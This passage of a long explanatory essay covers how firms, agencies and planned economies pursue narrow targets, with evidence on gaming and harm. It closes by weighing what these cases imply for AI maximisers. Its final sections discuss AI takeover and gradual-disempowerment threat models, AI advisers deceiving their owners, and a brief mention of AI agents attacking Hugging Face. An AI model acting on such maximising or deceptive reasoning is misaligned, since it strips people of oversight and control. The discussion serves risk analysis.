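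Private-equity firms might have bought chains that were already improving. To check, Bernstein and Sheen compared restaurants within the same chain. The chain owns and runs some of its restaurants, while independent franchisees own others. Both kinds have the same name and menu, but head office has much less control over the franchised ones. If the new owner caused the improvement, it should be greater in the restaurants the chain runs itself.

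After private-equity firms bought restaurant chains, health violations fell mainly in the restaurants the chains ran themselves, and the practices most dangerous to customers improved most. Chain-run and franchised restaurants had followed similar trends before the purchase, and the improvement grew over the next five years. Franchisees in the same postcode as a chain-run restaurant gradually caught up, probably because they had to compete with it. The chains also lowered their prices compared with direct competitors and employed slightly fewer people in each restaurant. In the published version, Bernstein and Sheen (2016) found that the changes were clearest when the private-equity partners had experience in the industry.

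Diners gained from the cleaner kitchens and lower prices. Some workers lost jobs, and nobody has added up all the gains and losses. But unless the workers' losses were large, the stronger pursuit of profit helped other people overall in this case.

A likely reason the two industries differ is that diners are better at punishing poor service. They pay for their own meals and can eat elsewhere next time. They can't see the fridge's temperature, but they may notice a dirty restaurant, and inspectors check the rest. On Yelp, a review site, chains with four more serious violations per inspection had ratings about a tenth of a star lower. Restaurants whose practices got worse were also more likely to close.

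Nursing-home patients are often frail or confused, may never have chosen a home before, and usually go to the nearest one. The government provides about 75% of the homes' revenue and publishes quality ratings, but earlier research found that the ratings had little or no effect on where patients went. A home can therefore spend less on care without losing many patients, much as a worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model neglects whatever the employer can't measure. In line with this, Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly at homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare.

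Two industries are not enough to prove this explanation, since they differ in many other ways. Bernstein and Sheen also mention an earlier study in which heavily indebted companies seemed to let product quality decline. A company that needs cash soon may risk losing customers later.

### DuPont and the price of getting caught

Customers can't protect people who never buy the product. For decades, DuPont used a chemical called C8 to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 escaped into the air and the Ohio River and got into drinking water. By 1984 DuPont knew C8 was in the local water supply but did not tell the public. Scientists later found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had created two years earlier, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 claims.

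Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used documents from the trials to examine why DuPont had polluted. They concluded that polluting was very bad for society but was the most profitable choice when DuPont made it, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of being caught. The pollution eventually cost the company about $1 billion, but the documents did not support the idea that managers were ignorant of the danger, that the company was merely unlucky, or that managers had betrayed the shareholders.

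A simple sum shows how a company can profit from pollution despite a huge penalty. Polluting pays if

cost of prevention > p × penalty / (1 + d)^t,

where p is the chance of having to pay, d is the discount rate and t is the number of years until payment. Suppose that prevention costs $20 million now and the penalty would be $1 billion in thirty years. At a discount rate of 10%, that penalty counts as only $57 million today, so polluting pays unless the chance of being caught is above 35%. At 2%, the penalty counts as $552 million, and a chance above 4% is enough to make prevention worthwhile.

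In this example, a more patient company does less harm, just as Clark's patient owner keeps more whales. But patience does not help if p is close to zero. DuPont had some control over p because it held most of the information about C8, and people could not sue over a chemical they did not know was in their water. Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's control of this information is one reason lawsuits, regulators and concern for the company's reputation all failed to stop the pollution.

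The DuPont case shows that the prospect of the truth eventually coming out does not always make a long-lived company behave well. We can't infer from it how often companies make the same choice. We know about DuPont because a farmer whose cattle were dying sued the company, and lawyers obtained its records. Other companies may have successfully hidden similar harm or paid to prevent it, and neither would have led to a trial like this.

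### Rules and the fall in pollution

If profit-seeking made growing harm inevitable, we would expect pollution to rise as industry expanded. Between 1990 and 2008, emissions of the main air pollutants from American manufacturing instead fell by about 60%, while output grew substantially. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) studied the reasons in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*

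Emissions can fall because factories make less, switch to cleaner products, or make the same products with less pollution. Shapiro and Walker found that most of the reduction came from making the same products more cleanly. If output rises by 20% while emissions fall by 60%, for example, each unit causes a third as much pollution as before.

Shapiro and Walker then used a model of firms and trade to work out why emissions fell. Environmental rules act as an implicit tax on pollution, since a factory may have to install filters or buy a permit. They estimated that this implicit tax doubled between 1990 and 2008 and explained most of the fall in emissions. Changes in productivity and trade explained much less.

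They inferred the implicit tax from how much firms polluted, rather than from the regulations themselves. Other reasons for cutting pollution, such as pressure from customers, could therefore appear in the model as stricter regulation. But the result is what Pigou's theory predicts.

*Long-Run Environmental Accounting in the U.S. Economy* estimates that air pollution did damage worth about 30% of national output after the Second World War and less than 10% in 2016. Output grew faster than output minus pollution damage before Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and more slowly afterwards. The timing suggests the law helped, though many other things changed too.

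Total damage can rise even as it falls as a share of output. Suppose output grows from 100 to 600 while damage falls from 30% of output to 10%. The damage doubles, from 30 to 60, but output minus damage rises from 70 to 540, so the benefits of growth exceed this particular harm by more than before.

Progress has also been uneven. Between 2008 and 2014, air pollution damage from utilities fell by more than half, while damage from agriculture fell by only 4%. By 2014 agriculture did the most damage of any sector, $230 billion compared with $150 billion for utilities. Tschofen and colleagues note that policy had concentrated on electricity. Power companies could also fit equipment to remove sulphur dioxide or switch from coal to gas, while farmers, according to Stanford University, had few ready ways to stop ammonia escaping from a field. The estimates for farms are less certain because nobody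 measures most farm emissions directly.

Improvements can also reverse. Clay and Muller (2019), in *Recent Increases in Air Pollution*, found that fine-particle pollution in American counties with monitors fell by 24.2% between 2009 and 2016 and rose by 5.5% over the next two years. Forest fires and windblown dust also produce fine particles, so the increase alone does not show that firms polluted more.

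## Public bodies and planned economies that pursue a target

Public bodies have no profit to judge themselves by, so they usually work to rules, budgets or numerical targets. Any of these can take the place of the purpose it was meant to serve. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how this happens with rules. An office needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules and promotes those who do. Over time, they come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in situations nobody foresaw. Merton called this the *displacement of goals*. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Richard Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because his trip to Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the five years of continuous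 residence that the rules required.

The officials in this story weren't maximising anything, so a fair test of targets has to include similar bodies that work without them.

### Agencies that want bigger budgets

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the heads of public agencies maximise their budgets. A larger budget tends to bring more staff, higher pay and more influence. The agency knows what its work costs, while the legislature that pays for it does not. David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency in this model finds the largest output it can produce for slightly less than the legislature thinks it is worth. It then exaggerates the cost of producing any less.

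Suppose the first unit of a service is worth 99.5 to the legislature, each further unit is worth 1 less, and each costs 60. The best output is 40 units, which are worth 3,200 and cost 2,400, for a gain of 800. The agency instead makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 80 units for 4,800, which is exactly what they are worth. Output is then twice the best level, and the whole gain disappears. But the legislature is no worse off than if the agency didn't exist, because it can refuse any offer that costs more than it is worth. Niskanen's model therefore predicts much waste but no net harm to others, as long as the legislature values the service as the public does.

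The evidence for the model is weak. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, noted that studies showing public agencies to be relatively inefficient had added to its influence; but an agency can be inefficient for many other reasons. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, reports that most tests have found the model to have limited validity. The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) calls the record mixed and notes that any test must assume something about how closely the legislature supervises the agency.

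Officials may not want the larger budgets that Niskanen assumed they seek. Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) used surveys of senior American federal officials and found that they tended to favour less spending than the general public, even in their own departments' areas. What officials say in a survey may differ from what they ask Congress for. By 1975, according to notes on adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and politicians* page, Niskanen had shifted his attention to the discretionary budget, the money left after an agency covers the minimum cost of its work. Niskanen (1996), in a reassessment reprinted in *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, conceded that his original framework was incomplete.

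The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy offered an alternative in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He observed that much of a large department's budget goes straight to pensioners, contractors or other public bodies, so senior officials gain little when the budget grows. An official who fights for more money also does the work alone but shares the benefits with every colleague. Dunleavy thought that senior officials would rather work in a small, prestigious office close to ministers and hand routine work to others. He called this *bureau-shaping*, and it helps explain why senior British civil servants cooperated with reforms that moved most of their staff into separate agencies.

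### Waiting times in English hospitals

A government can give officials a number to pursue, whatever their own aims, and dismiss those who miss it. England did this with hospital waiting times. No patient was to be waiting more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment by the end of March 2001. The limit fell in steps to six months at the end of 2005 and, according to the health economics research organisation OHE, to 18 weeks in 2008. The government published a star rating for each hospital, and managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs.

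Reported performance improved quickly. Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that by March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for planned treatment, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

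Some of the reported improvement was false. Investigators found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure that they would be seen within four hours of entering. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours there, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

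In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect of unmeasured work. Bevan and Hood could not say how common it was, because nobody systematically checked the figures and evidence of manipulation came to light mostly by chance.

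Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated the overall effect by comparing England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt the new regime. They subtracted the change in Scotland's waits from the change in England's. By this measure, the targets shortened the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile by 55 days. English hospitals also treated 11% more planned patients than they otherwise would have, so they had not simply stopped adding people to their lists.

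Part of the difference arose because waits in Scotland got longer. Propper and colleagues think waits in England would also have got longer without the targets, since waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's. Their related paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the size of the effect depended on the data used, but that the share of patients in England with long waits fell relative to Scotland in every version of the analysis.

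Propper and colleagues then looked for harm elsewhere. Emergency admissions and lengths of stay in England did not change relative to Scotland. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days of admission, normally about 16%, fell by 2.1 percentage points more in England than in Scotland. A target for planned treatment probably did not cause this difference, but the difference gives no sign that hospitals neglected emergencies. Within England, hospitals under more pressure from the target did not have higher death rates either.

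They did find some manipulation. When the share of a hospital's waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, the hospital suspended or removed 2% to 3% more people from its list. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been treated late or never, and that their measures covered only patients whom hospitals had treated. Death rates would also not include a patient who went blind. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Bevan and Hood: the targets helped many patients but seriously harmed some whom the measures did not count.

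The targets alone may not explain the rest of the gain. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* links the shorter waits of the 2000s to an increased supply of care as well as to targets. Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending and still found the effect, though they suspect generous budgets made it easier for hospitals to reorganise.

The gains and losses from a target are clearest in the case of the four-hour emergency target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that it cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes. It also distorted doctors' decisions, leading them to order more intensive treatment and admit more people. Yet mortality fell by 14%, probably because patients waited less. The proportional effect was smaller over a full year. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour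 NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the share of affected patients who died within a year of the visit fell from 9% to 8.7%, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. Although hospitals manipulated the target in several ways, it seems to have done far more good than harm.

### School ratings in Chicago and Texas

American schools provide evidence over a longer period, because researchers can follow pupils into their working lives. In the 1990s several states began publishing schools' test results and punishing schools that did badly. Teachers could respond by teaching better, teaching only what the tests covered, or cheating.

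Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated how many cheated in Chicago. They reasoned that if a teacher alters answer sheets, the class will make a large gain that year and a small one the next, when the pupils sit the test honestly. They therefore scored each class as

g² + (1 − h)²,

where g is the rank of its gain this year among all classes, from 0 to 1, and h is the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5. One that goes from the 95th percentile to the 5th scores 1.8. Jacob and Levitt combined this with suspicious patterns in the answers, such as half a class giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions.

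Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt concluded that serious cheating by teachers or administrators took place in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary school classes each year. To check, the school system gave some classes a second test under supervision. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, while other classes with large gains kept them. When Chicago attached more importance to the tests in 1996, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not elsewhere.

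Most classes therefore showed no sign of this kind of cheating, but honest teaching to a test can also be useless to pupils. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) examined whether pupils in Texas benefited later from pressure on their schools to raise pass rates. In 1995 the state rated a high school Low Performing if fewer than 25% of its pupils passed any one of the tenth-grade exams, and that rating could lead to layoffs or closure. The threshold rose by five percentage points a year, so a school could be safe one year and at risk of the rating the next. The study compared pupils who attended the same school in safe and at-risk years.

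When a school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils did better in mathematics, were more likely to finish a four-year degree and earned about 1% more at age 25. Nearly all the benefit went to pupils who had started with low scores.

By contrast, pupils at schools close to earning a high rating, called Recognized, gained nothing on average, and those with low scores went on to get less education and earn substantially less. Deming and colleagues found strong signs that these schools had classified weak pupils as needing special education, which exempted them from the tests that counted towards the rating.

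The arithmetic of pass rates may help explain the difference. Suppose a school has 100 pupils, 45 of whom would pass, and needs a pass rate of 50%. It can teach five more to pass or exempt 10 of the 55 who would fail. Suppose a second school also has 100 pupils, 75 of whom would pass, and needs a pass rate of 80%. It can also teach five more to pass, or it can exempt 7 of the 25 who would fail. Exempting pupils is easier for the second school, and each of its failing pupils is more likely to be exempted.

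Every school in the study was rated, so the study cannot show whether pupils would have been better off without ratings. But the same kind of target helped weak pupils in one group of schools and harmed them in another, depending on the easiest way for the school to reach it.

### Soviet output plans

For some sixty years, Soviet planners gave every state enterprise an output target. They often measured gross output, in physical units such as tonnes or in roubles. The rouble figure included the cost of materials, which rewarded waste. Suppose a factory has a target of 6,000 roubles and does 20 roubles' worth of work on each coat. If it uses 80 roubles' worth of cloth per coat, each coat counts as 100 roubles and it has to make 60. If it uses 40 roubles' worth, each coat counts as 60 roubles and it has to make 100.

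Bevan and Hood describe two other problems. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a manager who did very well could expect a harder target the next year. They quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Factories also neglected quality, which was hard to measure. Planning authorities might have stopped this, but their superiors judged them by the same figures as the factories, so they tolerated or even encouraged the manipulation. Press criticism of managers provided some check, but customers provided little because they often had nowhere else to buy.

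The targets did help to produce a great deal of steel, coal and machinery. Bevan and Hood credit the Soviet system with industrialising a backward economy and rebuilding it after the Second World War. Whether people were better off depends on how the country would have developed otherwise, which nobody can observe. The bad coats and idle capacity were mostly waste, but targets for compulsory grain deliveries contributed to the famine of 1932–33, in which millions of people died.

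### Grain quotas and the Chinese famine

China had an even deadlier famine in 1959–61. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015), by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, cites estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths. The state controlled the grain trade and required each region to deliver a quota, which it used to feed the cities and pay for imports of machinery.

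The 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than the year before, but an early version of the study estimated that it was still almost three times what the population needed to survive. Meng, Qian and Yared also found that more people died in regions that produced more food per person, although those regions had lower death rates in other years.

They explain both facts by the way the state set quotas. It took a larger share from regions that it expected to produce more, and could not adjust the quota when the actual harvest was smaller. Suppose that a person needs 90 units of grain a year to survive, and the state means to leave everybody with 120:

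| Grain per person | Productive region | Less productive region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 180 | 30 |
| Actual harvest, 15% lower | 255 | 127.5 |
| Left after the fixed quota | 75 | 97.5 |
| Left if the state takes the planned share | 102 | 102 |

With the fixed quota, people in the productive region starve. If the state had instead taken the planned 60% from one region and 20% from the other, everyone would have survived, and the state would still have collected 85% of the grain it wanted. Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that inflexible quotas account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths. Other causes include the drive to make steel, which took workers from the fields.

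The quota was a fixed amount, so an objective does not have to be unbounded to cause a famine. Limiting a target protects people only if the limit can be reached without taking what they need to live.

False reports made the quotas worse. In 1958 local officials competed to claim record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy, and Mao Zedong dismissed him. A campaign against critics followed, after which officials who reported hunger risked being treated as opponents. When grain fell short, some officials concluded that peasants were hiding it and searched their homes. China exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959.

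The people who were starving could do very little about it. They depended on communes for food, and a registration system introduced in 1958 restricted movement to the cities. Militias in some places stopped people from leaving to beg. China had no free press to report the deaths and no elections that could remove its rulers. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine, partly because its rulers would have to answer for one. China's government made large cuts in procurement only after millions had died.

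The combination mattered more than any one of these conditions. A government with rigid quotas but accurate reports could still have sent grain back to the villages. Even with false reports, many people could have left to find food if they had been free to move, and their arrival in the cities would have been hard to ignore.

### Why the outcomes differed

All these targets led people to manipulate figures or neglect things that didn't count. The amount of harm varied far more than the amount of manipulation did:

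| Target | Power of whoever set it | What the people affected could do | How the target changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English waiting times | Could dismiss managers | Complain, vote, go to the press | Became stricter every year or so |
| Texas exam results | Could lay off staff and close schools | Complain, vote, move to another school | Threshold rose every year |
| Soviet output | Controlled jobs and supplies | Write to newspapers, but rarely buy elsewhere | Rose after good years |
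| Chinese grain | Controlled food, movement and the press | Almost nothing | Did not fall in time when the harvest did |

A target-setter with more power could do more damage, partly because people had more to fear from telling the truth. An English manager might lose a job for reporting long waits, but a Chinese official who reported bad news in 1959 might face much harsher punishment.

How long a target stayed fixed is a less reliable guide to harm. The English and Soviet targets changed often, but usually by becoming stricter, which did not help the people they were harming. A better guide is whether news of harm can change the target before the harm becomes irreversible. A bad rule for eye clinics could last two years and cause dozens of people to lose their sight. Keeping a grain quota fixed for one bad year was enough to kill millions, because people cannot wait that long for food.

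### Famous failures and hidden ones

These cases are not a fair sample of public targets, because people write about the ones that went badly wrong. Some of the best-known stories may also be invented. A Soviet magazine printed a famous cartoon of a factory that had met its weight target by making one gigantic nail. The cartoon shows that readers recognised the problem, but it is not evidence that any factory did this.

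Successful targets attract less attention than failed ones. From 1967 the World Health Organization led an intensified campaign to reduce smallpox cases to zero, and in 1980 it declared the disease eradicated. Its staff at first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries. When that proved insufficient in some places, they concentrated on finding outbreaks and vaccinating people nearby. Some vaccinators used force, which the case count did not measure, but few would deny that the campaign did enormous good.

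There is also a bias in the other direction, because a manipulated target looks like a success. Bevan and Hood suggest that ministers may have preferred not to look too closely at English waiting times. The scale of the Chinese famine became clear only in the 1980s, when demographers could use new census data.

Jacob and Levitt avoided much of this problem by examining every class for which they had data, and Propper and colleagues by comparing whole countries. Such studies found manipulation by a minority, and average results were often good. But researchers can usually do this work only where governments keep honest records and let outsiders publish what they find. People harmed by a target can usually complain in those places too, so the findings may be a poor guide to the effects of targets in countries where they can't.

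## What firms and governments can tell us about AI maximisers

People have lived with large firms and governments for centuries. These organisations can do things no individual could, and they often pursue objectives that leave out much of what people value. Writers on AI therefore use them as evidence of how a very capable machine would behave. Some conclude that dangerous maximisers already exist, while others think people can keep such systems under control.

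### Firms as slow AI

In December 2017 two science fiction writers compared firms to the paperclip maximiser. One of them, Charles Stross, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a computing conference in Leipzig. He said that each has an overt goal, such as making cars or brewing beer, but all share an implicit goal of raising revenue, because a firm that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a larger one.

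A firm usually raises revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but it can also change its surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Stross's main example was the car industry. Cars need roads, fuel and favourable laws, so car companies pay lobbyists and sometimes bribe officials. Sprawling suburbs then make buses and trams less practical, so people depend more on cars. Stross counted car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers as parts of one maximising system that kills about one and a quarter million people a year. That figure leaves out the benefits of driving, so it does not establish net harm.

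Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He called this ability *insight* and realised that corporations lack it too. The people who run them are capable of insight, but the market does not reward them for using it. He argued that people expect governments to regulate corporations for this reason. He thought technology billionaires imagined ruthless machines because they had been ruthless themselves.

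In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that firms resemble AI maximisers but argued that the resemblance can't show that fears about AI are absurd. Stars resemble fusion power stations, and that doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might understand human values and be just as indifferent to them. If firms do behave like paperclip maximisers, that is a reason to take the fears more seriously.

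Chiang was more worried about firms than about machines. idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) quotes a later essay in which he described the danger as corporations that use AI to harm workers and the environment in pursuit of shareholder value. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) similarly distinguishes problems of technology, such as models that answer confidently without evidence, from problems of incentives, such as dividing AI's energy costs fairly. The two can occur together, since a company with poor incentives might also own a machine it can't control.

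In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano treated today's institutions as an early stage of the danger. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep whichever works. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would make society better, because no quick test would show whether it had worked. AI makes it possible to try far more strategies, so Christiano expected the pursuit of measurable goals to displace the pursuit of what people actually want.

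Suppose a government judges its police by the number of reported burglaries. Extra patrols would cut reports by 10 a month, whereas a more tedious reporting form would cut them by 50. A search through enough strategies will find the form. Christiano thought that people would correct such problems for a while by improving the measures, but that the system would eventually become too complicated for them to correct. They would then have to rely on more trial and error, which would also be aimed at measurable goals. People might never agree on when things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

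This forecast depends on the gap between a measure and its purpose growing faster than people can close it. English hospitals manipulated their waiting times, but the four-hour target still seems to have done more good than harm.

### Whether firms maximise anything

Economists have argued for decades about whether firms maximise profit. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, thought that managers have too little time and information to find the most profitable plan. In his account, they set a target, such as a 10% return, and search only until they find a plan that should achieve it. They raise the target if such plans are easy to find and lower it if they find none.

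In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition whose members want different things. Sales staff may want plenty of every product in stock, for example, while the finance department wants to keep stocks low. The members set acceptable levels for several goals instead of agreeing on a single objective, and they deal with conflicts one at a time. In good years, a firm may pay its members more than it takes to keep them, or employ more people than it needs. Cyert and March called this surplus *organisational slack*, and the firm can cut it in bad years.

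Armen Alchian had already suggested in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) why such a firm might still resemble a maximiser. Competition removes firms that lose money, so the survivors tend to use profitable methods, even if nobody chose them for that reason. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still driving will be on that road.

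As Alchian recognised, a firm must make a profit to survive, but it need not make the largest possible profit. The pressure to maximise profit therefore depends on the market. Suppose that a product sells for 20 and costs 18 to make, and that a filter to protect the neighbours adds 1 to the cost. A firm with the filter earns 1 per unit and survives. If rivals without filters drive the price down to 18, it loses 1 per unit and must remove the filter or close. Competition can therefore produce harm even if every firm is a satisficer. A firm with no rivals could keep its filter as long as its owners accepted less profit.

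Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives further reasons to doubt that firms are consistent maximisers. Firms are far better than individuals at work that people can divide up, so Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But business strategy, like the board game Go, is harder to divide up. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world Go champion even if it had chosen its best player. Executives also have their own interests. One who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit.

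### Why corporations have not destroyed the world

Grace used the comparison in the opposite direction. She took the standard argument that advanced AI threatens human survival and applied it to corporations:

- Corporations pursue goals, because that makes them useful.
- Their goals will probably be terrible for humanity, because nobody knows how to give them the right ones and most goals give a reason to seek control.
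- They are much more capable than individuals, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or gradually.

Applied to corporations, this argument implies a catastrophe that has not happened. Grace accepts that corporations seek power and cause problems, but other people and organisations have kept those problems more or less under control. This may be because corporations consist of people, are not clever enough, or do not pursue their goals consistently. If so, anyone who makes the argument about AI has to show that AI systems will differ in these respects.

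Grace considers the risk to human survival from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely. She also doubts that the market will favour extreme maximisers, because customers won't want systems whose side effects ruin their plans. It may still favour systems that pursue goals more single-mindedly than is best for society, since some of the side effects will harm people other than the customers.

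One reply to Grace is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. They grow by hiring people, who have different aims and find it harder to coordinate as their numbers rise. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Copies of the same program might coordinate far more easily. Rivalry also gives people a reason to keep building stronger AI systems. A political party that wins an election with advertising software will need something better once its opponents have the same software. On this view, AI systems will eventually cross a threshold that corporations never reach.

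But that threshold may rise as AI improves. A modern soldier could defeat many soldiers from 500 years ago but still can't conquer a country alone, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. AI systems could similarly keep each other in check, unless they work together against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that this can happen without anyone planning it, although some agents refused to take part.

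Arbital lists more specific differences between corporations and a possible superintelligence:

| | Corporation | Possible superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Could think and act much faster than people |
| Growth | Hires people who must explain things to each other | Could run many copies that cooperate perfectly |
| Improvement | Can't redesign its employees' brains | Might redesign its own software |
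| Internal restraint | Consists of people with lives to protect | Might contain nobody who objects |
| External restraint | Faces laws, equal rivals and trading partners | Might overtake everyone who could restrain it |

Even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to a plan that killed everyone, including them. These differences supply the conditions Grace asked for, but several entries for superintelligence are guesses. Software already runs quickly and is easy to copy, but it is much less certain that one system could get far enough ahead to ignore all its rivals.

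Corporations may also be the wrong organisations to examine. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and governments have a worse record. They have built nuclear arsenals and, by many accounts, come close to using them several times. Some have caused the deaths of millions of their own citizens, as China's did with its grain quotas. Governments also restrain companies, for example by barring them from having nuclear weapons, so companies' better record is partly due to state power.

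But governments don't fully support the case for catastrophe either. None has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Nuclear weapons also don't show what happens when an organisation maximises one quantity, because states built them for several reasons, including fear of each other. Governments' record is better evidence that powerful organisations are dangerous when nobody outside can restrain them.

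### Restraint through dependence

Firms and governments may behave tolerably well because they depend on people. Suppose a company could gain 100 by polluting a town's water, but would lose 40 because workers would leave, 50 because customers would go elsewhere, and 60 because voters would demand fines. Polluting would leave it 50 worse off. If machines replaced the workers, it would lose only 10. If it also sold mainly to other automated companies that would keep buying despite the pollution, it would gain 40, even after paying the fines.

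This explanation fits some of the evidence on firms. Restaurants, which had to persuade diners to come back, became cleaner under private-equity owners. Nursing homes could provide worse care without losing many patients.

Being needed gives people the power to protect themselves only if they can withhold what others need from them, as workers can when they are free to strike or resign. Slave owners needed the work of the people they enslaved, and China's government needed the peasants' grain, but neither the enslaved people nor the peasants could safely refuse to provide it.

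People don't always have to be useful to be protected. Many countries look after orphans and people who are too ill to work, perhaps partly because citizens who do work, vote and pay taxes care about them. This protection might disappear if those citizens lost their influence too, or it might last because the people in charge still cared. We can't learn from history which would happen, since no society has yet been able to manage without nearly everyone's work.

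### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could make people unnecessary without any machine trying to seize power. People influence the economy, culture and the state through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, but these systems also serve people because they rely on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If machines do most of the work, people lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what firms produce.

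States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed automated companies and policed its citizens with machines would need much less of their cooperation. Ideologies also depend on people, so one that ruins its followers usually declines as their communities fail. If machines could spread it too, it could go on doing damage after its human followers were gone.

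Nobody has to intend this outcome. Like the firm that kept its filter, a company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide. Companies that automate can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Attempts to protect people in one area may weaken their position in another. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a government that has little need for their work or taxes.

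Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between *relative* disempowerment, where people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, and *absolute* disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people receive 60 of a total income of 100 and spend 20 on necessities. AI then raises total income to 1,000, of which people receive 100. Their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but they can buy more than before if prices stay the same. But AI companies may bid up the prices of land and energy, which people also need. If this raises the cost of necessities to 40, people have 60 left over, compared with 40 at the start. If it raises the cost to 120, they can't afford them.

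Absolute disempowerment would harm others on balance by almost any standard. Relative disempowerment might not, because people could still be better off than they would have been without AI. Kulveit and colleagues still consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about people's standard of living might disagree.

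### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The most obvious objection is that people could own the machines. In the example, if people owned all the AI companies, they would receive the whole 1,000, although a few might receive nearly all of it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live on income from capital, but doubt that owners could supervise AI systems that work so fast and on such a large scale. Christiano similarly imagined investors whose advisers deceive them about what their money achieves. Such advisers are not doing what their clients want, so this part of the argument depends on AI systems failing their owners, or on owners no longer being able to tell whether the systems are succeeding.

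If AI systems faithfully served everyone, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that society as a whole could still drift away from what people want, even if each system followed its instructions. Similarly, every factory owner may want a clean river, but none can afford to be the only one with a filter. Laws can solve this problem, as they helped to do for American air pollution, but only while people still control the government, so early rules would be more useful than later ones.

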